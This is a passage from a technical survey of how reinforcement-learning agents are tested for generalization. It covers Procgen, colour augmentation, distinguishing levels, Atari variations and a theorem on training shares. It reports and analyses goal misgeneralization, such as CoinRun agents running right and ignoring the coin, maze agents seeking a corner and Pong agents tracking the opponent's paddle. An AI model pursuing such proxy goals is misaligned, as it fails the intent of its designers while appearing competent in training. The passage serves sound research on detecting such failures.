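Mirroring an image breaks this condition if the agent has to move left or right, because the correct actions swap. Recolouring breaks it if colour marks the goal. Suppose that, in the scene with a red and a blue disc, the augmentation sometimes swaps their colours. A network that responds identically to both versions will push the cube to the same place in both, which is wrong in one of them. A benchmark with only one disc would not reveal the problem, and this agent would even score better on it, since recolouring the scene no longer affects its behaviour.

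*Planckian Jitter* (2022) makes the same point about image recognition. Training a network to ignore colour helps it recognise vehicles, whose colour is irrelevant, but makes it worse at recognising birds and vegetables, where colour helps to identify the class.

Several reinforcement learning experiments found that colour augmentation did harm, but it is less clear that the loss of colour was the reason. In the most informative of these, Ko and Ok (2021, *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game with a single background, then tested them separately on new backgrounds and on new levels. Colour jitter randomly shifts the colours of the whole image, and random convolution passes the image through a random filter, which also changes its colours. The scores below are averages over seven games, relative to an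 agent trained without augmentation.

| Augmentation | When applied | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | During training | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Random convolution | After training | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Colour jitter | During training | 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | After training | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

The rows for augmentation during training show one of the four methods Ko and Ok tried. With all four, agents did better with new backgrounds and worse on new levels. A tester who measured only robustness to backgrounds would have missed the decline on new levels.

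Interference with reinforcement learning cannot explain all of this loss. In the version applied after training, a network learned to reproduce the finished agent's responses for both ordinary and altered images, and still lost 12 to 13% on new levels. But Ko and Ok do not show that the lost colour information was responsible, and colour hardly seems necessary for finding the goal in some of the seven games, such as CoinRun.

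Heist looks like a better candidate, since the player needs keys that match the colours of the locks. An agent trained without augmentation scored 9.2 on the training levels, while one trained with random colours and random cropping, using Raileanu and colleagues' method, scored 3.5. But when Ko and Ok applied the same two augmentations after training, the agent scored 9.1 on the training levels and 5.1 on new levels, where the agent without augmentation scored 4.1. So the augmentations did harm mainly by disturbing the learning process. Colour augmentation may also remove less information here than one would expect, because changing the colours of the whole image at once usually leaves a key and its lock looking alike.

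*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAD, calls for similar caution. In the Procgen game BigFish, its agent scored 4.3 on new levels without augmentation, 1.5 with colour jitter and 1.2 with random convolution. These drops may not mean that colour matters in BigFish, because rotating the images, which leaves colours intact, also lowered the score to 1.5. Colour augmentation helped on a version of CoinRun with unseen visual themes.

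Raileanu and colleagues offer a technical explanation for such drops. PPO weighs each action by how likely the new policy is to choose it relative to the old one. Before any update this ratio should be 1, but RAD computes it as

π(a | altered image) / π(a | original image)

which can be far from 1 even when the policy has not changed. Raileanu and colleagues kept the original images for this calculation and used the altered ones only in a separate term that rewards consistent responses. With greyscale and random convolution on the games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD did much worse than plain PPO, whereas their corrected method did about as well or better. The augmentations were the same, so changing or removing colour cannot by itself explain RAD's losses in those games.

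The results for the robot with the yellow cube are mixed. When Hansen and Wang trained the policy directly on images altered by random convolution, its return in the original scene fell from 14.5 to 0.2. SODA, which keeps altered images out of policy training, reached 14.4 with the same augmentation, so the robot could still learn the task. But the SODA agent scored only 1.4 when tested with random colours, even though its training was meant to make it robust to them. The same method worked well with random colours on the DMControl tasks, so the reason for the robot's low score is unclear.

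Results also differ between studies of the same environment. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that in the original experiments with Factor World, a simulated robot benchmark, colour jitter reduced overall generalization except when the training scenes varied very little. In the 2024 paper's own experiments on a pick-and-place task, colour jitter helped slightly.

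The mechanism is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence of how often it occurs. A cleaner test would use objects that differ only in colour and compare augmentations that preserve the distinction with ones that destroy it. *Planckian Jitter* suggests an augmentation that preserves such distinctions. It varies colours only as changes in natural lighting would, so the network learns to cope with different illumination without learning to ignore colour.

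## What new Procgen levels test

Procgen changes the levels themselves, whereas the visual distractor benchmarks keep the task and change how it looks. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced its 16 games, including a harder version of CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an alternative to the long-used Atari games, in which an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations and may do well by roughly memorizing its moves.

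In each Procgen game, a program picks the artwork and background, lays out the level, and decides where objects appear and when enemies arrive. In Maze, it builds mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In BossFight, it sets the boss's health and the order of its attacks. New levels therefore test more than robustness to changes in appearance, and Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying both the state and the observation. An agent that ignored backgrounds perfectly would still get lost in a new maze if it had only memorized routes through the old ones.

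### The protocol

Each game has an easy and a hard setting. In easy mode, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In hard mode, they recommend 500 levels and usually train for 200 million steps. The test is zero-shot and draws levels from everything the generator can produce at that setting. The usual measure of memorization is the generalization gap:

gap = average return on the training levels − average return on the full distribution

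Games differ in how many points they offer, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale the return R before averaging across games:

normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best achievable score, and R_min is the score of a blind agent, meaning one trained with its image hidden. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. The coin is worth 10, so the blind agent gets it on about half the levels, helped by the coin always being in the same direction. However, a high blind score does not prove that a goal has a fixed position. The blind agent scores 4 out of 10 on hard Maze levels, where the goal's position varies, presumably because it can solve small mazes by wandering.

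### More levels, less memorization

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The recommended 500 levels are deliberately too few to close it, so that researchers can use the benchmark to compare how well training methods generalize.

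In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. This is unusual because in supervised learning, a larger training set commonly lowers training performance. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum created by the mix of levels.

The original CoinRun study by Cobbe and colleagues gives exact scores for two related games. One is the first version of CoinRun, which is easier than Procgen's because the images show the character's velocity. The other is RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it.

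| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 74.1 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Agents needed more training levels to generalize in RandomMazes than in CoinRun. The generalization gap in RandomMazes was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell below 1 point only with 64,000. The maze agent has to remember where it has been, which may make generalization harder.

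Agents can also do better on new levels without more training levels. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, a small network scored 70.5 on new levels and a larger one 80.3, although both did almost perfectly on the training levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes a method that replays the training levels from which the agent can still learn most. It significantly narrowed the gap between scores on training and new levels in 7 of the 16 Procgen games in easy mode, and in 10 when combined with the augmentation method of Raileanu and colleagues.

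Another experiment in the Procgen paper shows how misleading training scores can be. Agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

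### What the generator never changes

Training and test levels come from the same generator, so any rule built into the generator holds in both. If two policies, one pursuing a proxy and the other the intended goal, earn the same return on every level the generator can produce, they also have the same generalization gap.

Training on more levels removes accidental regularities. In a set of 200 levels, one background might appear only where the best route starts with a jump, and an agent could learn to jump whenever it sees that background. A larger set would contain counterexamples to this habit, but not to the habit of running to the right-hand end.

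The experiments by Langosco and colleagues support this. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed at most 10,000 levels to close the gap. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 hard levels, and the agents still generally ignored the coin when it was moved.

A small gap is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the right goal. Kirk and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence of skill either, since an agent that moves at random also has a gap of about 0. Test scores rule out the random agent, but not a skilled agent with a proxy goal.

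### Which games tie the goal to a place

CoinRun is not typical of all 16 games. The table below follows the game descriptions by Cobbe and colleagues and takes the position of the cheese from Langosco and colleagues.

| Game | Goal | What varies | What always accompanies the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Collect a coin | Platforms, crates and obstacles | The coin is at the far right |
| Ninja | Collect a mushroom | Platforms and bombs | The mushroom is at the end of the level |
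| Leaper | Cross roads and a river to a finish line | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs | The finish line is beyond the last lane |
| Maze | Find a piece of cheese | The maze and the cheese's position | There is only one piece of cheese and nothing else to find |
| Heist | Steal a gem | The maze and the positions of locks and keys | The gem is behind the locks |
| Jumper | Find a carrot | Layout and obstacles | An on-screen compass points to the carrot |
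| Plunder | Hit enemy ships | Which types of ship are enemies, and where they appear | A sign in the corner shows the enemy colour |

Ninja has the same problem as CoinRun, because an agent that heads for the end of the level will find the mushroom there. Leaper also has a fixed destination, but reaching the far side is the goal itself, so "keep going forward" would be a harmful proxy only if the designer also wanted the agent to find finish lines elsewhere.

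Maze does not have this weakness because the cheese is at a random spot. An agent that always went to one corner would already do badly in training. Heist also rules out a fixed route, since the generator places the keys and locks at random, as long as the level can still be solved.

Randomizing positions rules out only proxies based on position. In Heist, the agent has to get through the locks to reach the gem, so an agent that has learned to open locks may behave much like one that has learned to get the gem. In Jumper, the compass always points to the carrot, so following it works as well as looking for the carrot, and new levels cannot show which of these an agent has learned.

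In Plunder, the player must hit enemy ships and spare friendly ones, and the generator varies which types are enemies. An agent that had learned to fire at one colour would often hit the wrong ships, so agents have to use the sign in the corner to tell them apart.

The link in CoinRun was also avoidable. The original study included a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random across the platforms. The agent has to collect them all and sometimes retrace its steps, so only running to the right would leave coins behind. This variant is not one of Procgen's 16 games.

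### The hidden games of the 2020 competition

Procgen was the basis for a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine learning conference. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that the competition added four games that participants could not access: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Almost all of the finalists relied on extensive tuning, and the hidden games kept teams from tuning their methods only to games they knew.

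Teams submitted training code, which the organizers ran from scratch on each game for 8 million steps, with at most two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalization track, agents could train on 200 levels per game and then played 1,000 randomly drawn levels. A second track measured how quickly agents learned and did not limit the number of training levels. The final score was the normalized return averaged over all 20 games, taking the best of three trials.

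The winning team scored 0.61 in the generalization track, where agents trained on only 200 levels, and 0.77 in the other track. The organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37. All ten finalists did worse in the generalization track, as one would expect if their agents partly memorized the training levels. Teams could submit different code to the two tracks, so the baseline gives a cleaner comparison between them.

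The hidden games test how well a training method works on a game its designers have not seen. They don't test whether a learned goal carries over to a new situation, because the organizers trained a new agent for each game. The agent that played Hovercraft, for example, had never played CoinRun. A method could score well and still produce agents with proxy goals. If a hidden game always put its goal in the same place, it would do so in all 1,000 test levels too, so an agent that had learned to go to that place would still succeed. Mohanty and colleagues name the four games but do not describe their rules, so it is unclear whether a proxy like this would work in any of them.

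Running a trained CoinRun agent in Hovercraft would not help much either, although it would be possible because Procgen's games share the same image size and set of 15 actions. There would presumably be no coin to pursue, and the agent would not know how to play, so a low score would most likely be a capability failure. To test a learned goal, researchers have to keep the same trained agent and game but move the goal.

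### Taking control of the generator

Procgen makes it difficult to change one particular factor in a level. A researcher can choose a difficulty setting and a seed, but cannot tell from the seed what the level will contain. Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks of this kind because the tester can vary little more than the number of training levels. To test one factor, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator's code apart.

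Kirk and colleagues recommend having a program supply variety while the researcher controls the factors under study. For example, in MiniHack, a set of tasks on a grid, researchers can specify parts of a level in a description language and let the program fill in the rest.

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives researchers similar control over Procgen. It exposes more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including how fast the character moves, how much of the level is visible and how many sections a level has. Researchers can change the settings between episodes and see the values used for each level. The added control slows each simulation step by only about 10%.

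With this version, researchers could train an agent on short Ninja levels and test it on long ones, or change how well the character steers in the air. These are useful tests of skill, but they do not separate the mushroom from the end of the level, because the mushroom is still at the end of a longer level.

C-Procgen can also change the rewards, but that would not show what the agent had learned to pursue, because in a zero-shot test the agent would behave the same whatever the new rewards were. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary between levels, the agent often needs some indication of the current goal.

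Tan and colleagues acknowledge that C-Procgen has no standard test protocol, and the settings they name do not include the goal's position. Langosco and colleagues modified the game itself to move the coin.

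## Test levels that separate the goal from its proxy

Moving the coin in CoinRun is a useful test only if running to the right-hand end no longer collects it. If the coin lands on a platform that the character has to cross anyway, an agent that ignores coins will still pick it up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define which levels can expose a proxy goal.

### Distinguishing levels, worked by hand

Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π; θ) its expected return in the same level under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

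argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ)

Here argmax stands for the set of policies that reach the highest value. A level is distinguishing, for a threshold C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the highest possible return under the intended goal:

Ṽ(π; θ) = max Ṽ and V(π; θ) < max V − C, for some policy π

A six-cell maze illustrates this. Cells A, B and C form the top row, and D, E and F form the bottom row. A mouse starts in E and at each step moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the mouse first reaches the cheese, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches corner A. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second, 0.81 on the third and 0.73 on the fourth.

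Corner A is two moves away, through either B or D. A policy is best for the proxy goal if it puts the mouse in A after two moves, whatever the mouse does afterwards. The table compares the returns of these policies with the best possible return under the intended goal.

| Level | Best possible return | Returns of corner-seeking mice | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in A | 0.9 | 0.9 | Non-distinguishing |
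| Cheese in B, wall between E and D | 1 | 1 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese in B, no wall | 1 | 0 to 1 | Distinguishing |
| Cheese in C | 0.9 | 0 to 0.73 | Distinguishing |
| Cheese in A, crumb worth 0.05 in B | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | Distinguishing only if C is below 0.05 |

With the cheese in A, both goals require the same two moves. In the second level, the wall blocks the way through D, so every corner-seeking mouse runs over the cheese on its first move. This level still doesn't show which goal a mouse has learned, even though the cheese has moved.

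Without the wall, a corner-seeking mouse's reward depends on its route. A mouse that goes through B gets the full reward, while one that goes through D and then rests in the corner gets 0. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. With the cheese in C, every corner-seeking mouse gets less than the full reward. Even one that fetches the cheese after visiting the corner reaches it only on the fourth move and earns 0.73 instead of 0.9. Levels like this make better tests because a mouse with the proxy goal can't pass by luck.

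A mouse that goes through D and then rests misses the crumb and earns 0.90 instead of 0.95. This makes the level distinguishing when C = 0 but not when C = 0.1, because a corner-seeking mouse can lose at most 0.05. The level isn't non-distinguishing either, so when C is above 0, some levels belong to neither class. A threshold above 0 makes sense in practice because trained agents rarely act perfectly, and a shortfall of 0.05 could simply come from small mistakes.

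The definition requires the best policies for the proxy goal to be among the best for the intended goal, but not the reverse. In the level with the wall, a mouse that stops at the cheese in B follows one of the best policies for the intended goal but earns nothing under the proxy goal, so the two sets of best policies differ. Yet no corner-seeking mouse loses any reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues care about whether pursuing the proxy goal ever loses reward, because training can discourage the proxy only in levels where it does. Likewise, a test that relies on the score can detect pursuit of the proxy only in those levels.

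A level also separates only some pairs of goals. Moving the cheese to C separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but not from "go to the yellow thing". A tester therefore has to guess the proxy before building the test, and an agent that passes may still be pursuing a proxy that nobody thought of.

### Moving the goal and changing the reward

In the notation for appearance shifts, moving the cheese changes the distribution of starting states and nothing else:

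training: (ρ₀, P, r, g) → test: (ρ₀′, P, r, g)

The cheese still gives a reward of 1, so a mouse that learned to fetch cheese can still get the best possible return. Suppose the tester instead leaves the cheese in A but changes the reward function r, so that reaching F gives a reward of 1 and the cheese gives none. This change does not affect behaviour in a zero-shot test, as with altered rewards in C-Procgen, so the cheese-seeking mouse and the corner-seeking mouse both go to A and get no reward. Their scores fall equally, even though the cheese-seeking mouse learned what the designer wanted.

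Keeping the reward function fixed is straightforward in CoinRun because the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, wherever it is. It is harder when the test contains objects whose reward was never specified in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward for the intended goal is available in levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

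### Four kinds of proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues built four tests by altering Procgen games, each breaking a different regularity. They trained the agents with PPO and tested them zero-shot. The behaviour was consistent across several training runs.

| Kind of proxy | Game | Regularity in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin at a random reachable spot | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
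| Location | Maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the upper right corner |
| One visual feature instead of another | Maze | The goal is a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually chose the gem |
| A means instead of the end | Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

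In the CoinRun training levels, an agent behaves the same way whether it has learned to get the coin, go to the wall at the end, or keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues favour "keep moving right" as the description of what their agent learned, because the agent kept going right when they let it pass through the end wall.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned a location as its proxy, while the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move in a particular direction. Inferring an agent's goal from its value estimates alone is therefore risky.

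**Location.** Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the Maze game with the cheese always in the same corner, then tested it with the cheese placed randomly, as in the ordinary game. The agent still found its way through new mazes, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to seek a location if the goal is always there during training, but it doesn't show that agents trained on the ordinary game have this flaw.

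**One visual feature instead of another.** In the second maze experiment, the yellow line appeared at random spots in training, so its position could not serve as a proxy. The test then offered a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. With that sample size, the true rate is roughly 81 to 94%. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but mostly moved competently to the gem.

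Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals because it was given for yellow lines, and the test contains none. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines, as Langosco and colleagues note, but it is the right choice if the designer wanted yellow objects.

The experiment also tests only one pair of objects, so it can't show that agents prefer colour to shape in general. The agent might have chosen the gem for some other reason. Researchers could check this by training a second agent on yellow gems and then offering it a yellow line and a red gem.

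Keys and Chests, a modified version of Heist, tests whether an agent has learned to pursue a means instead of the end. The agent picks up keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In a training level with three keys and six chests, the agent needs every key. In a test level with six keys and three chests, it needs only half of them, but it still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the top right corner of the screen.

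Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward. "Collect keys" fits the formal definition less well than the other proxies, because an agent that collected keys but avoided the chests would have earned nothing in training. The training levels therefore already separated pure key collecting from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behaviour more loosely, as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

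The return can hide this kind of mistake. An agent that collects three surplus keys and then opens all the chests gets the same undiscounted reward as one that collects only the keys it needs. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of the last chest by only about 10%. The agent's path shows the mistake much more clearly than the return, because a tester can count the surplus keys the agent picks up while a chest is still closed.

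### Pong and the opponent's paddle

These four tests use regularities that researchers knew about in advance. But a proxy can go unnoticed for years, even in a game as simple as Atari Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained on it can rely on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game moves that paddle toward the ball's height, so an agent can do well by copying the paddle's height.

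The finding came from agents designed to be easy to inspect. They extract named features from the game, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then choose an action with a decision tree. Users could see which features the tree relied on and remove the opponent's position. Agents retrained without it had to use the ball, which corrected the problem.

An ordinary neural network was harder to diagnose. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent failed even to catch the ball. Maps of the most influential parts of the image didn't reveal this dependence on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

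*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 such variations on 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not available, so the software overwrites values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The opponent's vertical position is then a poor guide to the ball's when the agent has to catch it.

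The follow-up study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), expanded the set to more than 224 variations on over 33 games and tested more algorithms. Its agents had trained for 200 million frames, compared with 10 million for the 2024 agents. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

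| Player | Study | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2024 | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Humans | 2024 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| PPO | 2025 | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 2025 | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 2025 | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 2025 | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 2025 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 2025 | 9 | 6 |

PPO agents trained on the lazy version in 2024 reached a score of 18.1, so it is not too hard to learn. The humans played poorly in both versions, but the change did not make them worse. On lazy Pong they did about as well as the PPO agents trained on the ordinary game, which had outscored them by almost 30 points before the change.

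IMPALA is an exception. Its 95% confidence intervals are 7 to 11 for the ordinary game and 1 to 10 for the lazy one, so it may not have lost any skill. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm, but that claim is too strong for Pong. They suggest that IMPALA is more robust because of how it collects data and updates its policy, but it differs from the other agents in several ways, and no experiment in the study isolates the cause.

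It is also debatable whether the Pong agents have a wrong goal. They may be trying to stay level with the opponent, or they may equally be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where it is. Both studies and the original report treat the result as misalignment, and Blüml and colleagues describe the agents as using the paddle to estimate the ball's position. Under the distinction Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw between a shortcut in the goal and a shortcut in the policy, that is a shortcut in the policy.

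The scores can't show whether the agent learned the proxy goal or just became confused, but the paddle's movements could help. An agent pursuing the proxy goal would skilfully line up with the motionless opponent while the ball flies past, whereas erratic movement probably means the agent is confused. The version with an invisible opponent is less informative because it removes what the agent would be following.

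### What the other Atari variations test

Most variations in the 2025 study are meant to make the game easier, or no harder. An agent may do worse on a harder game simply because the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues argue that failure on an easier game shows that the agent never learned the task properly.

About 130 people, at least eight for each of 15 games, played to test whether the changes really were simplifications. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15. Average human performance rose in 13 of the games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, which declined least of the deep agents, still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the games. Since everyone played the altered version last, practice may explain some of the human improvement, but it could hardly explain the contrast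 with the agents.

The study gives good evidence that the agents are brittle but much weaker evidence about their goals, because many of the variations do not separate the intended goal from any plausible proxy. Colouring the player's boxer red in Boxing cut PPO's score from 99 to −1. Colouring the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut its score from 391 to 4, although colouring all the blocks red did no harm. The recoloured games have no obvious rival goal, so the most likely explanation is that the agents no longer recognised the objects.

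In Freeway, a similar case, the player guides a chicken across a road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. DQN's score fell from 27 in the ordinary game to 0 in this variation, and PPO's fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. Some agents may have learned to time their movements by the traffic, but they would still be pursuing the intended goal, only with a flawed skill.

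Kangaroo looks more like a test of goals. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey while monkeys attack her, and earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Without the monkeys and their coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. One could conclude that the agent had learned to punch monkeys rather than to reach the joey.

This reading has two problems. First, punching monkeys earns points in the original game, so an agent that does so pursues something that is rewarded. If the designer cares only about the rescue, the reward is misspecified. Second, the joey may be hard to find by trial and error, and an agent that never learned the way to it would fail in the safe version whatever its goal. In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on the safe version, and it scored 0 there too. They think the original agents failed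 because they never received a reward for reaching the end of the level.

Some results show that an agent can be robust to changes in appearance but not to changes in the game. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the objects in the scene instead of the ordinary image. One of them scored 96 in Boxing and 96 again with the red boxer, but −65 when the boxers switched positions, a failure that a recolouring test alone would have missed. The interval for the last score is wide, from −97 to −18, but the fall is far too large to be chance.

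### When a misleading colour marks the body

Correlations can also break in continuous control tasks without any object moving. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) modifies four DMControl tasks so that the agent controls one of two bodies. In cartpole, for example, the bodies have poles of different lengths. The best policy is different for each body.

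At the start of each training episode, the program picks body A or B with equal probability and then picks a colour. Body A is blue 95% of the time and otherwise green, and body B is green 95% of the time and otherwise blue. An agent can therefore usually tell from the colour which body it has. One test reversed these probabilities, and another made the two colours equally likely for each body.

They used SVEA, an augmentation-based method, as their baseline and added a training task called CMID. For CMID, a separate network learns to tell the agent's internal features from shuffled versions, in which one feature is combined with the other features from a similar moment. The visual network learns to make the two indistinguishable. This discourages it from mixing correlated properties, such as colour and pole length, in a single feature. These are the zero-shot returns, averaged over five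 training runs:

| Task | SVEA, reversed | With CMID, reversed | SVEA, uncorrelated | With CMID, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | 233 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walker walk | 461 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Finger spin | 634 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Hopper stand | 686 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

CMID helped in every case, although the hopper results for SVEA vary so much between runs that the advantage there is uncertain. Dunion and colleagues report that the correlation kept SVEA from learning an optimal cartpole policy for any combination of body and colour, and that SVEA did worst on the rare combinations. The low scores after the reversal therefore partly reflect incomplete learning during training.

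Strictly speaking, this is an appearance shift. Both bodies remain equally common and move as they did in training, and the reward function is the same. Only the probability of each colour given the body has changed. Unlike an ordinary distractor test, this one contains no new colours or new combinations of colour and body, so an agent can fail it only by relying on how often each colour and body occurred together in training.

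It is hard to see this as a test of goals, because the pole has to end up upright whichever body the agent has and whatever the body's colour. An agent that mistakes a green body A for body B will apply the wrong forces and let the pole fall, which is a capability failure. One could invent a goal that fits this error, but it would be as trivial as the goal one could attribute to the bottle cap.

The results on new colours support this reading. Dunion and colleagues tested the trained cartpole agents in 216 colours. SVEA averaged 220, about the same as it scored with the reversed correlation, while SVEA with CMID averaged 692. SVEA seems to have been sensitive to colour in general, rather than pursuing a goal that the colour identified. The experiment is therefore best seen as a subtler test of whether an agent can ignore irrelevant features.

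A small change in the design would make it a test of goals. Suppose an arm can reach for a large sphere or a small one, and only reaching the large one is rewarded. In training, the large sphere is red and the small one green in 95% of episodes. In testing, the colors are swapped, so the large sphere is green and the small one red in 95% of episodes. An agent that had learned "go to the red sphere" would reach for the small sphere in most test episodes and get no reward. It would still reach skillfully, so its choice of sphere would show whether it had learned to pursue color or size.

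## How often training already separates the goal from its proxy

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better on levels with randomly placed coins if the coin had also been randomly placed in a few of their training levels. If one group trains a new method with a few such levels and another trains an older method with none, the new method may score higher for that reason alone. A benchmark therefore has to fix, or at least report, the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call α.

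### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal on it can lose reward, and non-distinguishing otherwise. In what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent faces afterwards. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because pursuing the proxy then rarely loses reward during training but can lose reward on nearly every level afterwards.

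The other quantity in their argument is a tolerance, ε. Training rarely produces a perfect policy, so a policy counts as trained if its average return on the training levels is within ε of the best possible. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy counts as trained even though it is optimal for the proxy goal on all the later levels. On those levels, its average return under the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible, where C is the threshold in the definition of a distinguishing level.

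The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most

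α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε

Later, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average shortfall exceeds βC.

As an example, take α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and suppose that the best policy earns 0.9 on every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.9 if the cheese is there and 0 if it is elsewhere. Its average return in training is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891

This is only 0.009 below the best possible return, so the mouse counts as trained. If the cheese is then never in the corner, the mouse earns 0 instead of 0.9.

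With α = 0.05, the same mouse would fall 0.045 short in training and would no longer count as trained. But a mouse that loses only 0.3 on each distinguishing level, perhaps because it visits the corner before fetching the cheese, would fall just 0.015 short and still count as trained. In general, a policy that loses L on each distinguishing level stays within the tolerance as long as αL ≤ ε. Adding distinguishing levels therefore first rules out the proxies that lose the most on each one.

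The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. A mouse that always fetches the cheese also counts as trained, and the theorem does not predict whether a training run will produce that mouse or one that pursues the proxy. Nobody knows ε for a real training run, so researchers can't use the theorem to calculate how often training must separate the goal from its proxy to be safe. They have to find that share by experiment.

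### How large the share has to be in practice

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. They then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level. Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when its placement was random in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares helped further. The researchers tested no share between 0% and 2%, so a much smaller one might also have worked.

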